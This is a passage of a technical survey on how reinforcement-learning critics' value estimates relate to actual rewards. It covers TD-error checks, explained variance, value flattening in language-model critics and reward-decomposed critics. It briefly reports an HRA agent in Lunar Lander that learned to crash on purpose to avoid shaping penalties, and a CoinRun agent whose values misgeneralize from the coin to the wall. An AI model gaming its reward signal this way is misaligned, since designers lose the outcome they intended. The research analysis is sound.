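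The averaging is essential because individual TD errors mostly reflect luck. Even an exact critic has a TD error of +2.12 at the fork when the run leads to the gem, −3.12 when it hits the trap and −1.12 when it finds nothing. These errors average to zero, but in a plot of one unlucky run, the critic would appear to seriously overestimate the fork's value.

Bootstrapping also spreads mistakes to earlier states, an effect that *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* (2019) calls leakage. A critic that values the gem at 5.6 overestimates every state on the way to it, but its average TD error is zero everywhere except at the gem. The TD errors therefore locate the faulty step more precisely than a list of overvalued states would.

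The sign of the errors matters as well as their size. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show that errors in neighbouring estimates can cancel. If a critic overestimates every state by the same amount c, its average TD error is only −(1 − γ)c. With a discount of 0.99, an overestimate of 100 everywhere produces an average TD error of −1 per step, which looks no worse than the effect of random errors of ±1 in the estimates. If the average TD error in a state typically has a magnitude of 1, the typical value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. Their experiments confirmed the problem: critics trained to minimize these errors directly had smaller ones than critics trained by ordinary bootstrapping, but their values were less accurate. (The paper defines the TD error with the opposite sign, so its version of the identity has no minus.)

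The errors also have to come from fresh rollouts, since training data may lack some states the policy reaches. Suppose no state gives any reward, and the data contain only a step from state A to state B. With a discount of 0.9, a critic that outputs 9 for A and 10 for B has a TD error of zero on that step, although both true values are zero. A rollout that continued past B would expose the mistake.

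### A key after the doors are gone

Even a critic that was accurate in the environment it learned in can develop a residual when the environment changes.

In another invented game, an agent carrying a key has a 20% chance at each step of reaching a locked door. The door then opens, which uses up the key, gives a reward of 7 and ends the episode. With a discount of 0.9, the value v of carrying a key satisfies v = 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 0.9 × v, so v = 5. The critic has learned this value and outputs 5 whenever the agent has a key. It still outputs 5 after the designers remove all the doors.

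Rollouts in the original game give 5 for doors and a residual of 0, while rollouts in the changed game give 0 for doors and a residual of 5. The critic and its output are the same in both cases. The first count shows what the critic learned to predict, and the second shows that this prediction no longer holds in the changed game.

In the changed game, each step brings no reward and leads to another state that the critic values at 5, so the TD error is always 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. A plot of the TD errors therefore has no sudden drop, and the overestimate disappears only gradually. After ten steps, the discounted errors add up to −3.26, and the remaining 1.74 is the critic's discounted value for the last state. Someone who stopped there and added that discounted value to the count would report a residual of 3.26 instead of 5.

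Langosco and colleagues found something similar in a trained critic. They trained an agent in CoinRun, a platform game, with a reward of 10 for reaching a coin that was always beside the wall at the right-hand end of the level. They compared the critic's output on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. A high value at the wall was a good forecast in training levels because the coin was there, but if the coin is somewhere else, the same output forecasts a reward that the agent will not receive at the wall.

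The game with keys and chests poses the same problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) contrasts the actual reward with a hypothetical one that also rewards collecting keys. The two rewards favour nearly the same behaviour in some levels, but different behaviour in most levels with ten keys and three chests. The sample has to include levels where the favoured behaviour differs to test whether a critic values keys only for the chests they open.

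### Confidence intervals and the choice of states

All the uncertainty in a residual comes from the count. The earlier batch of 100 rollouts, with 54 gems and 22 traps, gives a total of 1.76 and a residual of 0.34. The residual's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.65, which barely excludes zero. Narrowing the interval to ±0.1 would take about 1,000 rollouts.

Checking one state is also not enough to judge a critic. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025), which studies a method for controlling simulated robots, notes that errors accumulate at the initial state, where overestimation is easiest to see. Testing only there could make the critic look worse than it is elsewhere. A better sample includes states from throughout the policy's runs, plus any rare states that matter for the question.

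Averaging the residuals over many states shows whether the critic tends to over- or underestimate, but errors in opposite directions cancel. Averaging their absolute values avoids this, but noise in the counts then looks like error in the critic. With a standard error of 0.16 per state, even an exact critic would show an average absolute residual of about 0.13. Likewise, if we test an exact critic at 100 states with 95% intervals, about five of the intervals will exclude zero by chance.

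Sajed, Chung and White (2018), in *High-confidence error estimates for learned value functions*, give a procedure with a guarantee. They measure the error at each state relative to its true value:

error = min( c, |critic − true value| / (|true value| + τ) )

The division accounts for large differences in scale between values. A prediction of −990 for a true value of −1,000 is good, while a prediction of −11 for a true value of −1 is bad, although both are off by 10. The constant τ keeps the error from becoming huge when the true value is near zero, and c caps it, since there is little point in measuring precisely how bad a very bad estimate is. With τ = 1, the coin game's error is 0.47/2.63, or 18%.

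Their bound on the average error adds up the uncertainty from testing a limited number of states, cutting rollouts short and averaging a limited number of rollouts. The number of states needed is:

m = c² ln(4K/δ) / (2ε²)

Here K is the number of critics tested, ε is the error allowed from sampling states, and δ is the allowed probability that the whole guarantee fails (not a TD error). With c = 1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, testing one critic requires 877 states. Testing 1,000 critics on the same states requires only 2,258, because the required number grows logarithmically with K.

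The rollouts take most of the computation. At each state, the procedure keeps sampling returns until a confidence interval based on their observed variance is narrow enough. Sajed and colleagues tested this on two standard problems, Mountain Car and Puddle World. Tightening the accuracy from 5% to 1% raised the number of returns per state from roughly 1,000 to 10,000 in Mountain Car, and from roughly 100,000 to a million in Puddle World, where some regions have large and highly variable rewards. They estimate that the procedure typically uses 10 to 100 times more samples than necessary, because it has to work for any distribution of returns within known limits.

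For a single decomposition, ordinary confidence intervals are usually more practical. The guarantee is more useful for comparing many critics, because the same stored counts can be used for all of them. It applies to the average error over the sampled distribution of states, so a critic can have a low average error and still be badly wrong in a rare state. It also doesn't cover the individual components, which need their own intervals.

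### When explained variance is misleading

Training software often reports a cheaper measure of the critic's quality called explained variance, which *EVPO* (2026) describes as a standard indicator:

explained variance = 1 − Var(target − critic's estimate) / Var(target)

A score of 1 means the critic predicts every target perfectly, up to a constant, and a score of 0 means it does no better than a constant guess. The target determines what we can infer about future rewards from the score.

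Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, show how the measure can fail. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems, rewarding it only at the end of each answer. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the critic estimated the final reward. Its training target mixed the final reward with the critic's own earlier estimates for later tokens. Explained variance against this target quickly approached 1, but policy training remained unstable, and the high score did not mean the critic could predict the actual rewards.

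The mixing parameter in that experiment, λ, was 0.99. For a token n steps from the end, the final reward has a weight of 0.99ⁿ in the target. The weight is 0.37 at 100 steps and 0.00004 at 1,000 steps. Early in a long answer, the target therefore consists almost entirely of the critic's earlier outputs, which a critic can match without learning much about the reward. When Qi and colleagues used the final reward alone as the target, explained variance fell to a more reasonable level and training became more stable.

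*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) measures explained variance against observed outcomes, on runs held out from training. This avoids the problem, but even a perfect critic can get a low score. *EasyPPO* (2026) splits the variance of returns into the variance of the true values across states and the variance that remains once the state is known. A critic can explain at most the first part. In the four states of the coin game up to and including the fork, an exact critic would explain 3% of the variance of returns, because nearly all of that variance comes from what happens after the fork.

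Explained variance is also unaffected by constant error. If we added 0.47 to every estimate of an exact critic, its explained variance would not change, but the average residual would show the bias.

### Three senses of explaining a critic

Suppose that the residual is zero, with a narrow confidence interval. Whether the account then explains the critic depends on what "explain" means.

An explanation matches the critic's output in the weakest sense when its component values add up to the number the critic gives. A zero residual supports a match only in this total, because a critic that ignored the trap and undervalued the gem by 0.36 would also output 1.63. Such a coincidence is less likely if the residual is zero in many varied states, especially if some forks have no trap and others have no gem.

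A stronger explanation would include the training rewards that caused the output. A critic trained in a game with a guaranteed reward of 2.01 at delay 2 and nothing afterwards would output 1.63 at the start of the coin game and have a residual of zero, even though its training included no gems or traps. Its estimates for the next two states would also be right, but at the fork it would output 0 instead of 1.12. Testing more states can rule out that training history, but finding the actual causes requires training records or experiments that change the training.

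An explanation can also describe the critic's internal computation: which features of the state it uses and how it combines them. The CoinRun critic's output was high near the wall whether or not a coin was visible. In the original levels, a count would correctly attribute the value there to the coin, and the residual could be zero, but the count would still poorly describe how the critic computes its output.

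The distinction between predictions and outcomes matters even for an exact critic, as Beechey and colleagues show with Tic-Tac-Toe between two perfect players. Every game ends in a draw, so the true value of every position is zero. An exact critic therefore outputs zero everywhere, and no square influences its prediction. But when the opponent has two in a row, those two squares matter a great deal to the outcome, because the agent would lose if it did not react to them.

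### True to the model or true to the data

A closely related question arises when researchers explain ordinary predictive models with Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its input features. Each feature gets credit for the average change in the output when its value becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known. Researchers disagree about how to fill in the features that are still unknown. The observational approach draws them from cases that match the known features, which preserves correlations, while the interventional approach draws them independently of the known features.

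The critic from the key game shows the difference. Suppose half of its training states had both a key in hand and a door on the map, and the other half had neither. The critic outputs 5 with a key and 0 without one, and doesn't use the door. Its average output is 2.5, so a state with a key and a door has 2.5 points of credit to divide. The observational approach gives 1.25 each to the key and the door, because knowing about either one reveals the other. The interventional approach gives all 2.5 to the key.

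Chen and colleagues call the interventional result "true to the model" and the observational result "true to the data", and tested both on two problems. In the first, a model predicted which borrowers would default. Chen and colleagues changed each applicant's most important features to average values, and the predicted risk fell much further when they ranked the features by the interventional method. In the second, they used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking found more of the 40 because it credited informative genes that the model had left out.

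The main objection to the interventional approach is that it tests the model on impossible inputs. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives the example, from census data, of a husband who has never married. Beechey and colleagues favour the observational approach, arguing that an agent's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret. They also argue that neural networks tend to use every feature to some degree, so a guarantee of zero credit for unused features matters less.

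Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, see faults in both interventional and observational explanations. Interventional explanations can differ greatly between two models that agree on all realistic inputs, because the models differ on unrealistic ones. Observational explanations can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. As a compromise, Taufiq et al. intervene on features but only count inputs that fall within a realistic region. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between interventional and observational explanations as a source of controversy.

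Rollouts are true to the data in this sense, since they show what the environment and policy produce. Finding out what the critic responds to requires changing its inputs, and the objection about impossible inputs then has to be taken seriously. But a state that never occurred in training may be common later. A key without any doors was an unrealistic input until the designers removed the doors, and after that it was the only kind of key state the agent would meet.

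## How far trained critics depart from the rewards that arrive

Several research groups have compared trained critics with many rollouts from the same states. Most were studying why policy training goes wrong, but their measurements also show how large the residual (the critic's estimate minus the count) tends to be and what critics miss.

Most recent work concerns language models that solve problems. A state is the question plus the answer written so far, and each action adds one token. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, usually with no discount. The true value of a state is therefore the probability that the model will finish with a correct answer. Researchers can also restore a state easily by feeding the partial answer back to the model and letting it continue.

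### Early measurements

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas and colleagues (2018) studied critics on control tasks. Many training methods subtract the critic's estimate from the return to get the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than expected. A more accurate critic makes the advantage and the resulting policy updates less noisy. To approximate the true value, Ilyas and colleagues fitted a separate function to returns from 5 million state-action pairs collected under the current policy. This function reduced the noise in the updates far more than the agent's own critic did. According to the summary in *Towards Combining On-Off-Policy Methods for Real-World Applications* (2019), the agent's critic was only marginally better than no critic, but even this small gain significantly improved the agent's performance.

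The experiment measured the critic by its effect on training, so we can't tell from it how wrong the critic was in any particular state. Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, write that critics for continuous control still get stuck in local optima and have trouble fitting the actual returns.

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) compared a critic's estimates with average rewards state by state. They trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics, ran 256 rollouts from each reasoning step, and counted the critic as correct if its estimate was within 0.05 of the rollouts' average reward. Its accuracy started low and rose to 65%. They also sampled five next steps from the same state and checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the best one. For most of training, it did little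 better than chance (20%). Its errors grew towards the end of an answer, perhaps because early steps resemble the training data and later ones are more varied.

An accuracy of 65% is less impressive than it sounds. Kazemnejad and colleagues' method, which replaces the critic with the average of nine fresh rollouts, scored 70% to 90% on the same test. But that average is always a multiple of 1/9, so if the true value is 0.5, the estimate is off by at least 0.056, which is outside the test's margin of 0.05. The method can score so well only if success is either almost certain or almost impossible from most states. At such states, a critic can be within the margin without making fine distinctions.

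The same critics had an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9, which Kazemnejad and colleagues took as a sign that the critics were well trained, even though they were nearly useless for choosing between next steps.

### A benchmark on which critics barely beat an average

In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built the State Value Estimation Benchmark to compare methods of estimating values. For the main test, they took about 1,000 mathematics problems and sampled about 5,000 partial answers from a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They kept only problems that the model solved between 10% and 80% of the time. The reference value for each partial answer is the average reward of 20 rollouts, and a method's score is the average absolute difference between its estimates and the reference values.

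They held the policy fixed and trained the critic on stored rollouts, so the critic didn't have to keep up with a changing policy. They compared its estimates with the average reward of 40 answers to the same problem, which is the same for every state in an answer.

The group average had an error of 0.164. On data it had not seen, the critic had an error of 0.161 or 0.169, depending on how its training target mixed actual rewards with its own estimates. When the critic was trained on the test data, its error fell to 0.152 or 0.158. Its estimates were mostly very close to the group average. The critic had learned roughly how hard each problem was, but little about how well the answer was going.

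Some of this error comes from noise in the reference. The average of 20 rollouts has a variance of p(1 − p)/20, where p is the true value. Even in the worst case, when p is 0.5 everywhere, this noise would give an exact critic an average error of only 0.088.

Another result from the benchmark gives a better estimate. Chen, Dong and colleagues also tested a single rollout as an estimator, using a model with 3 billion parameters. A single rollout gives 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected absolute difference from an independent reference is:

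p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

The measured difference on the same type of problem was 0.223, so p(1 − p) averages about 0.11. The reference then has a variance of about 0.0056 and a standard error of about 0.075, so an exact critic would show an average error of at most about 0.06 against it.

Noise in the reference adds less than 0.06 to the trained critic's score, because independent errors add in squares and noise matters less when the critic's own errors are large. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped, removing the noise would lower the critic's best score from 0.152 to about 0.14 and the group average's from 0.164 to about 0.15, a drop of only about 0.01 in each. These figures are approximate because the two tests used different models. Even if every state had a true value of 0.5, noise would account for only about 0.03 of the critic's score.

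The tests with the larger model cover five types of problem. The critics in this table had trained on the test data.

| Problems | Group average | Trained critic | One rollout | Two rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with many numbers | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.223 | 0.133 |
| General mathematics | 0.208 | 0.187 | 0.235 | 0.160 |
| Science | 0.215 | 0.198 | 0.272 | 0.188 |
| General questions | 0.202 | 0.185 | 0.283 | 0.139 |
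| Programming | 0.157 | 0.144 | 0.162 | 0.113 |

The critic's error is 8% to 10% lower than the group average's, but an estimate from two rollouts is more accurate than the critic on every type of problem. A very small number of rollouts would therefore be a more accurate guide than these critics to which rewards follow from a state.

### Why the values flatten

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* calls this failure value flattening and offers two explanations. One of them starts from the critic's training loss. With no discount and a single reward R at the end, every state in an answer has the same training target, R. Let v(t) be the critic's estimate at token t and v̄ its average over the T tokens of the answer. Each error splits into two parts:

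v(t) − R = (v(t) − v̄) + (v̄ − R)

When we square this and average over the answer, the cross term vanishes because the deviations from v̄ sum to zero:

(1/T) Σₜ (v(t) − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σₜ (v(t) − v̄)²

The last term is the variance of the critic's estimates within the answer, so the loss penalizes estimates that change. If the critic outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 during a correct answer, the loss is 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.31. A critic that outputs 0.5 throughout has a lower loss, 0.25, even if the rising estimates were right.

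This penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because the average loss over all possible answers is still lowest when every estimate equals the true value. Suppose an answer has two states. The first has a true value of 0.5, and the second has a value of 1 or 0, with equal probability. An exact critic has a loss of 0.125 on every answer, half of it from the variance penalty. A critic that always outputs 0.5 avoids the penalty but has a loss of 0.25. The exact critic has a lower total loss because its estimates are closer to R on average, which more than offsets the penalty. However, a critic needs enough data and training to learn to tell good second states from bad ones.

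The other explanation is that this is hard to learn because neighbouring states in an answer differ by only one token. The critic represents them in nearly the same way, so training on one moves the other's estimate in nearly the same direction. Measurements during training confirmed that nearby tokens produced similar updates and that the similarity decreased with distance. Training on thousands of such states therefore adds much less information than training on thousands of unrelated ones would.

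To test whether flattening also occurs outside language models, the study used FrozenLake, a grid game in which an agent tries to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The agent's moves are partly random, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 while anything else gives 0. The value of each square is therefore the probability of reaching the goal from there, and the critic's estimates can be compared with the true values. As the maze grew, with the training settings unchanged, the estimates became smoother across the grid and less accurate. But the critic probably also trained less on each square in larger mazes, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of size from that of too little training.

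The proposed remedy trains the critic at only three points in each answer, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, plus one near the end of long answers. The evaluation used 64 answers from a model with 4 billion parameters and ran 128 to 256 rollouts at each of 19 points in every answer, at least 155,000 in total. With each answer's average removed, the sparsely trained critic's squared error was lower than the standard critic's by 36% at the 30% point, 11% at the 60% point and 21% at the 90% point.

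These improvements support the idea that training on every token contributes to flattening, but most of the error remains. The new critic was trained on these same three points, so the improvement could be smaller elsewhere. Because each critic was compared with rollouts from its own policy, some of the difference between the critics may come from the policies.

### Which states the critic overestimates

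A flat critic should overestimate bad states and underestimate good ones. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Start Classifying*, found this pattern in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They estimated the true values of partial answers to competition problems with 256 rollouts each, sorted the states into ten groups by true value, and averaged the critic's error in each group. The standard critic gave estimates that were too high where the answer was likely to fail and too low where it was likely to succeed. (They plot the true value minus the estimate, so their signs are the reverse of the residual's.)

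The standard critic's estimates can also be calculated from the advantages that Zhou, Li and colleagues report, because the advantage in this setting is the final reward minus the critic's estimate. At training step 30, the critic's average estimate was 0.22 on correct answers and 0.10 on wrong ones. By step 300, the averages had risen to 0.77 and 0.60, an increase that the policy's improvement over the same period only partly justified.

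Their alternative is a critic trained as a classifier, which assigns probabilities to 101 small ranges of value and outputs the average. Its bias stayed near zero in all ten groups, but errors in opposite directions can cancel within a group, and by other measures the critic was far from exact. Its expected calibration error was 0.21. This is the average gap between the critic's estimates and how often the answers succeed, computed over groups of states with similar estimates. At step 300, its average estimates were 0.54 for correct answers and 0.47 for wrong ones, so it gave wrong answers lower values than the standard critic did but separated them less from correct ones.

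### Whether the critic moves when the value moves

*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines changes in value within an answer. When the model made a false claim about the solutions of an equation in one example, the success rate of rollouts fell by 0.992, while the critic's estimate rose by 0.036.

To see how common this was, they sampled eight answers to each of 64 problems from an 8-billion-parameter model at five stages of training. They ran 128 rollouts from each of nine points in every answer, then checked whether the critic's estimate and the success rate moved in the same direction between neighbouring points. During training, the critic's accuracy fell from 50.34% to 45.91%, slightly worse than random guessing.

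Part of the disagreement is noise. Near a true value of 0.5, the difference between two averages of 128 rollouts has a standard error of about 0.06. If the true value rose by 0.03, even an exact critic would agree with the measured direction only 68% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only those changes that were larger than their estimated standard error. They also compared three critics trained for the same fixed policy:

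| Critic | Correct direction, all measured changes | Correct direction, larger changes only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, squared error | 50.5% | 51.2% |
| Standard, cross-entropy loss | 50.7% | 51.1% |
| Cumulative, cross-entropy loss | 52.7% | 53.9% |

Removing the noisiest changes hardly helped the standard critics. The policy was fixed both here and in the State Value Estimation Benchmark, so neither result can be due to a critic lagging behind a changing policy.

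By Bayes' rule, each new token multiplies the odds of success by the probability that the model writes that token in an answer that will succeed, divided by the probability that it does so in one that will fail. If the odds are even and the next token is twice as likely in a successful answer as in a failed one, the odds become 2 to 1 and the value rises from 0.50 to 0.67. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions, so the cumulative critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the sum into a probability.

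This makes the critic's estimate a sum of contributions from tokens already in the answer, so it doesn't show which future rewards make up the value. Wang and colleagues also note that the learned contributions need not equal the true ratios. The cumulative critic followed changes in value better than the standard critic, and its lead grew to between 4 and 7 percentage points during ordinary training, when each critic was tested on its own policy's answers. But with the policy fixed, it still got the direction wrong for 46% of the larger changes.

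### What a flat critic does to a decomposition

When a critic gives the same value to different states, rollouts can show differences between those states that its output doesn't represent. Suppose a critic for the coin game outputs 1.63 in every state. At the start, the component values add up to this output, so the residual is zero. One step after the fork, the critic still outputs 1.63, although the true value is 3.60, all from the gem, for an agent heading for the gem and 0 for an agent that will find nothing.

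The state's value rose after the fork because the gem had become certain, but this does not explain the critic's output, which did not rise. Someone who checks the residual only at the start and then uses rollouts to explain what happens later can easily think it does.

A better check is whether the difference between the critic's estimates for two states matches the difference between their counts. Any constant error cancels, so a critic that overestimates everything by 0.47 passes, while a flat critic fails. The pairs of states should match the intended explanation. If the question is why one step in an answer was a mistake, the check should compare the states just before and just after that step.

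*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* found that the standard critic became better at distinguishing successful answers from failed ones during training, even as its estimates varied less within each answer. Rollouts may therefore help explain why such a critic gives one problem a higher value than another, but they are much less likely to explain how its estimate changes from one step to the next.

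A critic with a flat output may still have information about the state in its network. Chen, Dong and colleagues estimated values by averaging the rewards of stored answers, giving more weight to those whose internal representations in the language model resembled the current state's. On general mathematics, this method had an error of 0.145, compared with 0.187 for the trained critic. The representations came from the policy's network, so the result does not show what the critic encodes, but a very similar network clearly held information that the critic's output did not use.

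### How far the results extend

These language-model experiments all use a single kind of reward, usually given once at the end, so the residual shows only whether the critic misjudges the probability of success. It remains unclear how such errors would be distributed among several reward sources, such as coins, gems and traps.

The variance penalty also changes when rewards arrive along the way. Let G(t) be the return from step t and Ḡ its average over the episode. The same algebra gives:

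(1/T) Σₜ (v(t) − G(t))² = (v̄ − Ḡ)² + (1/T) Σₜ [(v(t) − v̄) − (G(t) − Ḡ)]²

The loss now penalizes estimates that fail to vary with the return. When the agent finds the gem in a run of the coin game, the return is 3.92 just before it collects the coin and 3.24 just after, so the training targets within a single run reflect that the coin is gone. The critic can learn that the gem was uncertain only by comparing runs that went different ways at the fork. A critic in a game like this might therefore represent the coin well but give estimates that do not vary with the gem or the trap, though these experiments did not test that.

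The models are also small or mid-sized. Most of the measurements come from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters working on mathematics, and many belong to the Qwen family. Wang and colleagues trained models with up to 9 billion parameters and list larger models and rewards other than 0 or 1 as open questions. A larger critic might distinguish more states, but it would also have more to distinguish if the answers were longer.

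FrozenLake suggests that flattening is not unique to language, but it too has only one reward. Lunar Lander would be a more informative test because it has several reward terms, and a critic with a separate output for each can be compared with the count one term at a time.

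## Retraining the critic with a separate output for each reward

A critic with several outputs can separate the reward contributions that a single-output critic adds together as it learns. Each output estimates only the part of the value that comes from one reward source, one future time step or one kind of future state. These methods all need further training and produce a new critic, which may not explain the original critic's estimate.

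### One update for each source

Let Vᵢ be the output for source i. Its TD error has the usual form but includes only that source's reward:

δᵢ = rᵢ + γ Vᵢ(next state) − Vᵢ(present state)

*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) uses TD errors of this kind to train critics for robots. The outputs usually share all but the last layers of one neural network.

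In the coin game, the ordinary update gives the state before the fork a single value, 2.01. With separate outputs, the same state gets 1 for the coin, 0.9 × 1.62 = 1.46 for the gem and 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.45 for the trap. These values add up to 2.01 but stay separated by reward after the update. Since the rewards rᵢ add up to r, the errors δᵢ always add up to the TD error of the summed critic.

If all the outputs learn from runs of one policy, they all describe that policy. A critic that values actions needs more care. Its estimate Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The output for source i moves towards

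rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ is an action in that state. The outputs add up to the value of a single policy only if they all use the same a′.

Most work with separate outputs has aimed to improve learning, and some still does. *VaDar* (2026) can give its critic one output per subgoal, so that what the network learns about one subgoal helps with the others. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) applies one network to each goal in turn and adds the results, which lets it handle goal sequences of any length.

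### When each source picks its own best action

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) divides an agent into subagents, each with its own reward function. Each subagent estimates a value for every action, and an arbitrator picks the action with the highest total. If the subagents learn by Sarsa, which updates their estimates using the action the whole agent takes next, the agent reaches a globally optimal policy. If they use Q-learning, each subagent's update assumes the next action will be the one it values most highly, and the agent's behaviour is globally suboptimal.

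The Hybrid Reward Architecture, or HRA, uses separate favourites anyway. van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, designed it to speed up learning. One reward source often depends on only a few features of the state, so its value is easier to learn than the total. But when each output assumes its own best action, the sum tends to be too high:

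Σᵢ maxₐ Qᵢ(s, a) ≥ maxₐ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

In the coin game, the coin and trap outputs are predictions for an agent that takes the safe route to the second coin, while the gem output is a prediction for an agent that takes the risky route. These predictions can't all describe the same run, because the agent can take only one of the routes.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) uses a corrected update called decomposed reward Q-learning, or drQ. It finds the action with the highest total, a′ = argmaxₐ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s′, a), and uses that action to update every output. The table shows what each method would learn for the start of the coin game. The Sarsa column is for an agent that explores the safe route in 10% of runs.

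| Reward source | Sarsa with exploration | HRA | drQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 0.88 | 1.47 | 0.81 |
| Gem | 1.06 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Trap | −0.33 | 0 | −0.36 |
| Total | 1.61 | 2.65 | 1.63 |

The Sarsa figures are correct for the exploring agent but not for one that stops exploring after training. The HRA figures don't match any policy, and they can lead to bad decisions. Suppose that just before the fork, the agent could leave the game for a guaranteed reward of 2. Going on to the fork is worth 0.9 × 1.12 = 1.01, but HRA's outputs for it add up to 2.27, so the agent would turn down the 2.

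Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that drQ, when it stores its values in a table, converges to an optimal policy and to the correct component values of that policy. The usual proof for Q-learning requires every update to shrink the distance to the correct values. Individual components don't meet this condition early in training, because their targets shift whenever the overall best action changes, but Juozapaitis and colleagues show that they meet it after a finite number of updates.

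They tested the methods in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure, where they could calculate the exact component values of the agent's current policy. The errors of the neural-network version of drQ and of a Sarsa version fell almost to zero, so exploration distorted the Sarsa version's values little here. HRA's errors stayed large, and its agent got stuck in the cell directly below the treasure, where it kept moving right, into a wall, until the episode ended. Moving up would have collected the treasure but ended the episode. After bumping into the wall, the agent could still go for the treasure or the gold, and HRA counted both toward the value of moving right.

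Other papers make similar corrections. *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which trains two-legged robots to walk, takes the next action a′ from the agent's actual policy. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) compares HRA's update with that of RD², a method that, like drQ, uses the action with the highest total value.

### Explaining a choice between two actions

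If the critic estimates a separate value for each reward under each action, the agent's preference for one action over another can also be split by reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the list of per-reward differences a reward difference explanation. At the fork in the coin game, the risky route gains 1.62 from the gem but loses 0.90 from the second coin and 0.50 from the trap, for a net advantage of 0.22.

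Such a list can be long when there are many sources, so they also define a minimal sufficient explanation, which starts with the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. Here the disadvantages add up to 1.40, and the gem alone exceeds that. The explanation then adds the smallest set of disadvantages that makes every listed advantage necessary. For the fork, the explanation is that the gem outweighs the second coin. This is easy to read but leaves out the trap, which would be a serious omission for anyone interested in safety.

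In Lunar Lander, these explanations showed that the agent's choices depended almost entirely on shaping rewards. Near the landing pad, where avoiding a crash should matter most, the main reasons for firing the engine were the shaping terms for speed and distance to the pad. The HRA agent learned to crash on purpose. Just before one crash, it preferred to do nothing because its outputs for fuel, speed and stability all favoured avoiding further penalties.

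### SAC-D

Q-learning suits problems with a short list of actions. For methods that train a policy alongside a critic, MacGlashan and colleagues give a simple recipe. Give the critic one output per source, apply the usual update to each output with only its own reward, and add the outputs together before using them to improve the policy. SAC-D applies this recipe to soft actor-critic (SAC) and treats the entropy bonus as one more source. (In the update, this bonus should be −γα log π(a′|s′), where α is the bonus's weight and π(a′|s′) the policy's probability density for the next action. The published algorithm omits the minus sign.)

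The recipe alone performed significantly worse than SAC, and MacGlashan and colleagues made two changes to fix this.

SAC uses two critic networks and takes the lower of their two estimates as its target, because a policy trained to choose actions with high estimates also favors actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose one network gives 0.9 for the coin, 1.1 for the gem and −0.3 for the trap, a total of 1.70, while the other gives 0.8, 1.3 and −0.5, a total of 1.60. Taking the lower figure for each source gives 0.8 + 1.1 − 0.5 = 1.40, which is below both totals. Separate minima thus make the sum too low, just as HRA's separate maxima make it too high. SAC-D instead picks the network with the lower total and uses all of its outputs, which here gives 1.60.

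The other change addresses conflicts between outputs, where an adjustment to the shared layers that helps one output harms another. Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) reweights the adjustments computed from each output's error so that the output that benefits least from each step improves as much as possible. In practice, it gave less weight to outputs with very large errors.

MacGlashan and colleagues compared the methods in eight simulated environments: Lunar Lander, two versions of a two-legged walker on rough ground, and five MuJoCo robots. With both changes, the agents scored slightly higher overall than SAC agents, though with a wider spread. Without CAGrad, they did about as well as SAC or slightly worse, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they did much worse. Ant episodes rarely end in failure, so the training data contain few examples of it. A failure cuts off all future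 rewards and penalties. These partly cancel in the total, but each separate output must learn a large change. When episodes could no longer end in failure, the two methods' scores were much closer.

The changes slow training by very different amounts. On the harder walker, SAC ran 174 training steps per second, SAC-D without CAGrad ran 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad ran 26. CAGrad is slow because it solves a small optimization problem at every step.

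High scores show that the extra outputs don't necessarily harm the policy, but checking whether each output is accurate requires comparing the outputs with the rewards the agent receives.

### A flat landing prediction and positive crash values

MacGlashan and colleagues made that comparison in Lunar Lander, one source at a time. Most outputs matched the later rewards well, but all the predictions went flat near the end of an episode, which was wrong for the landing reward. The simulator gives that reward many steps after touchdown, and the agent's observations don't change in between, so the critic could not predict how soon the reward would arrive.

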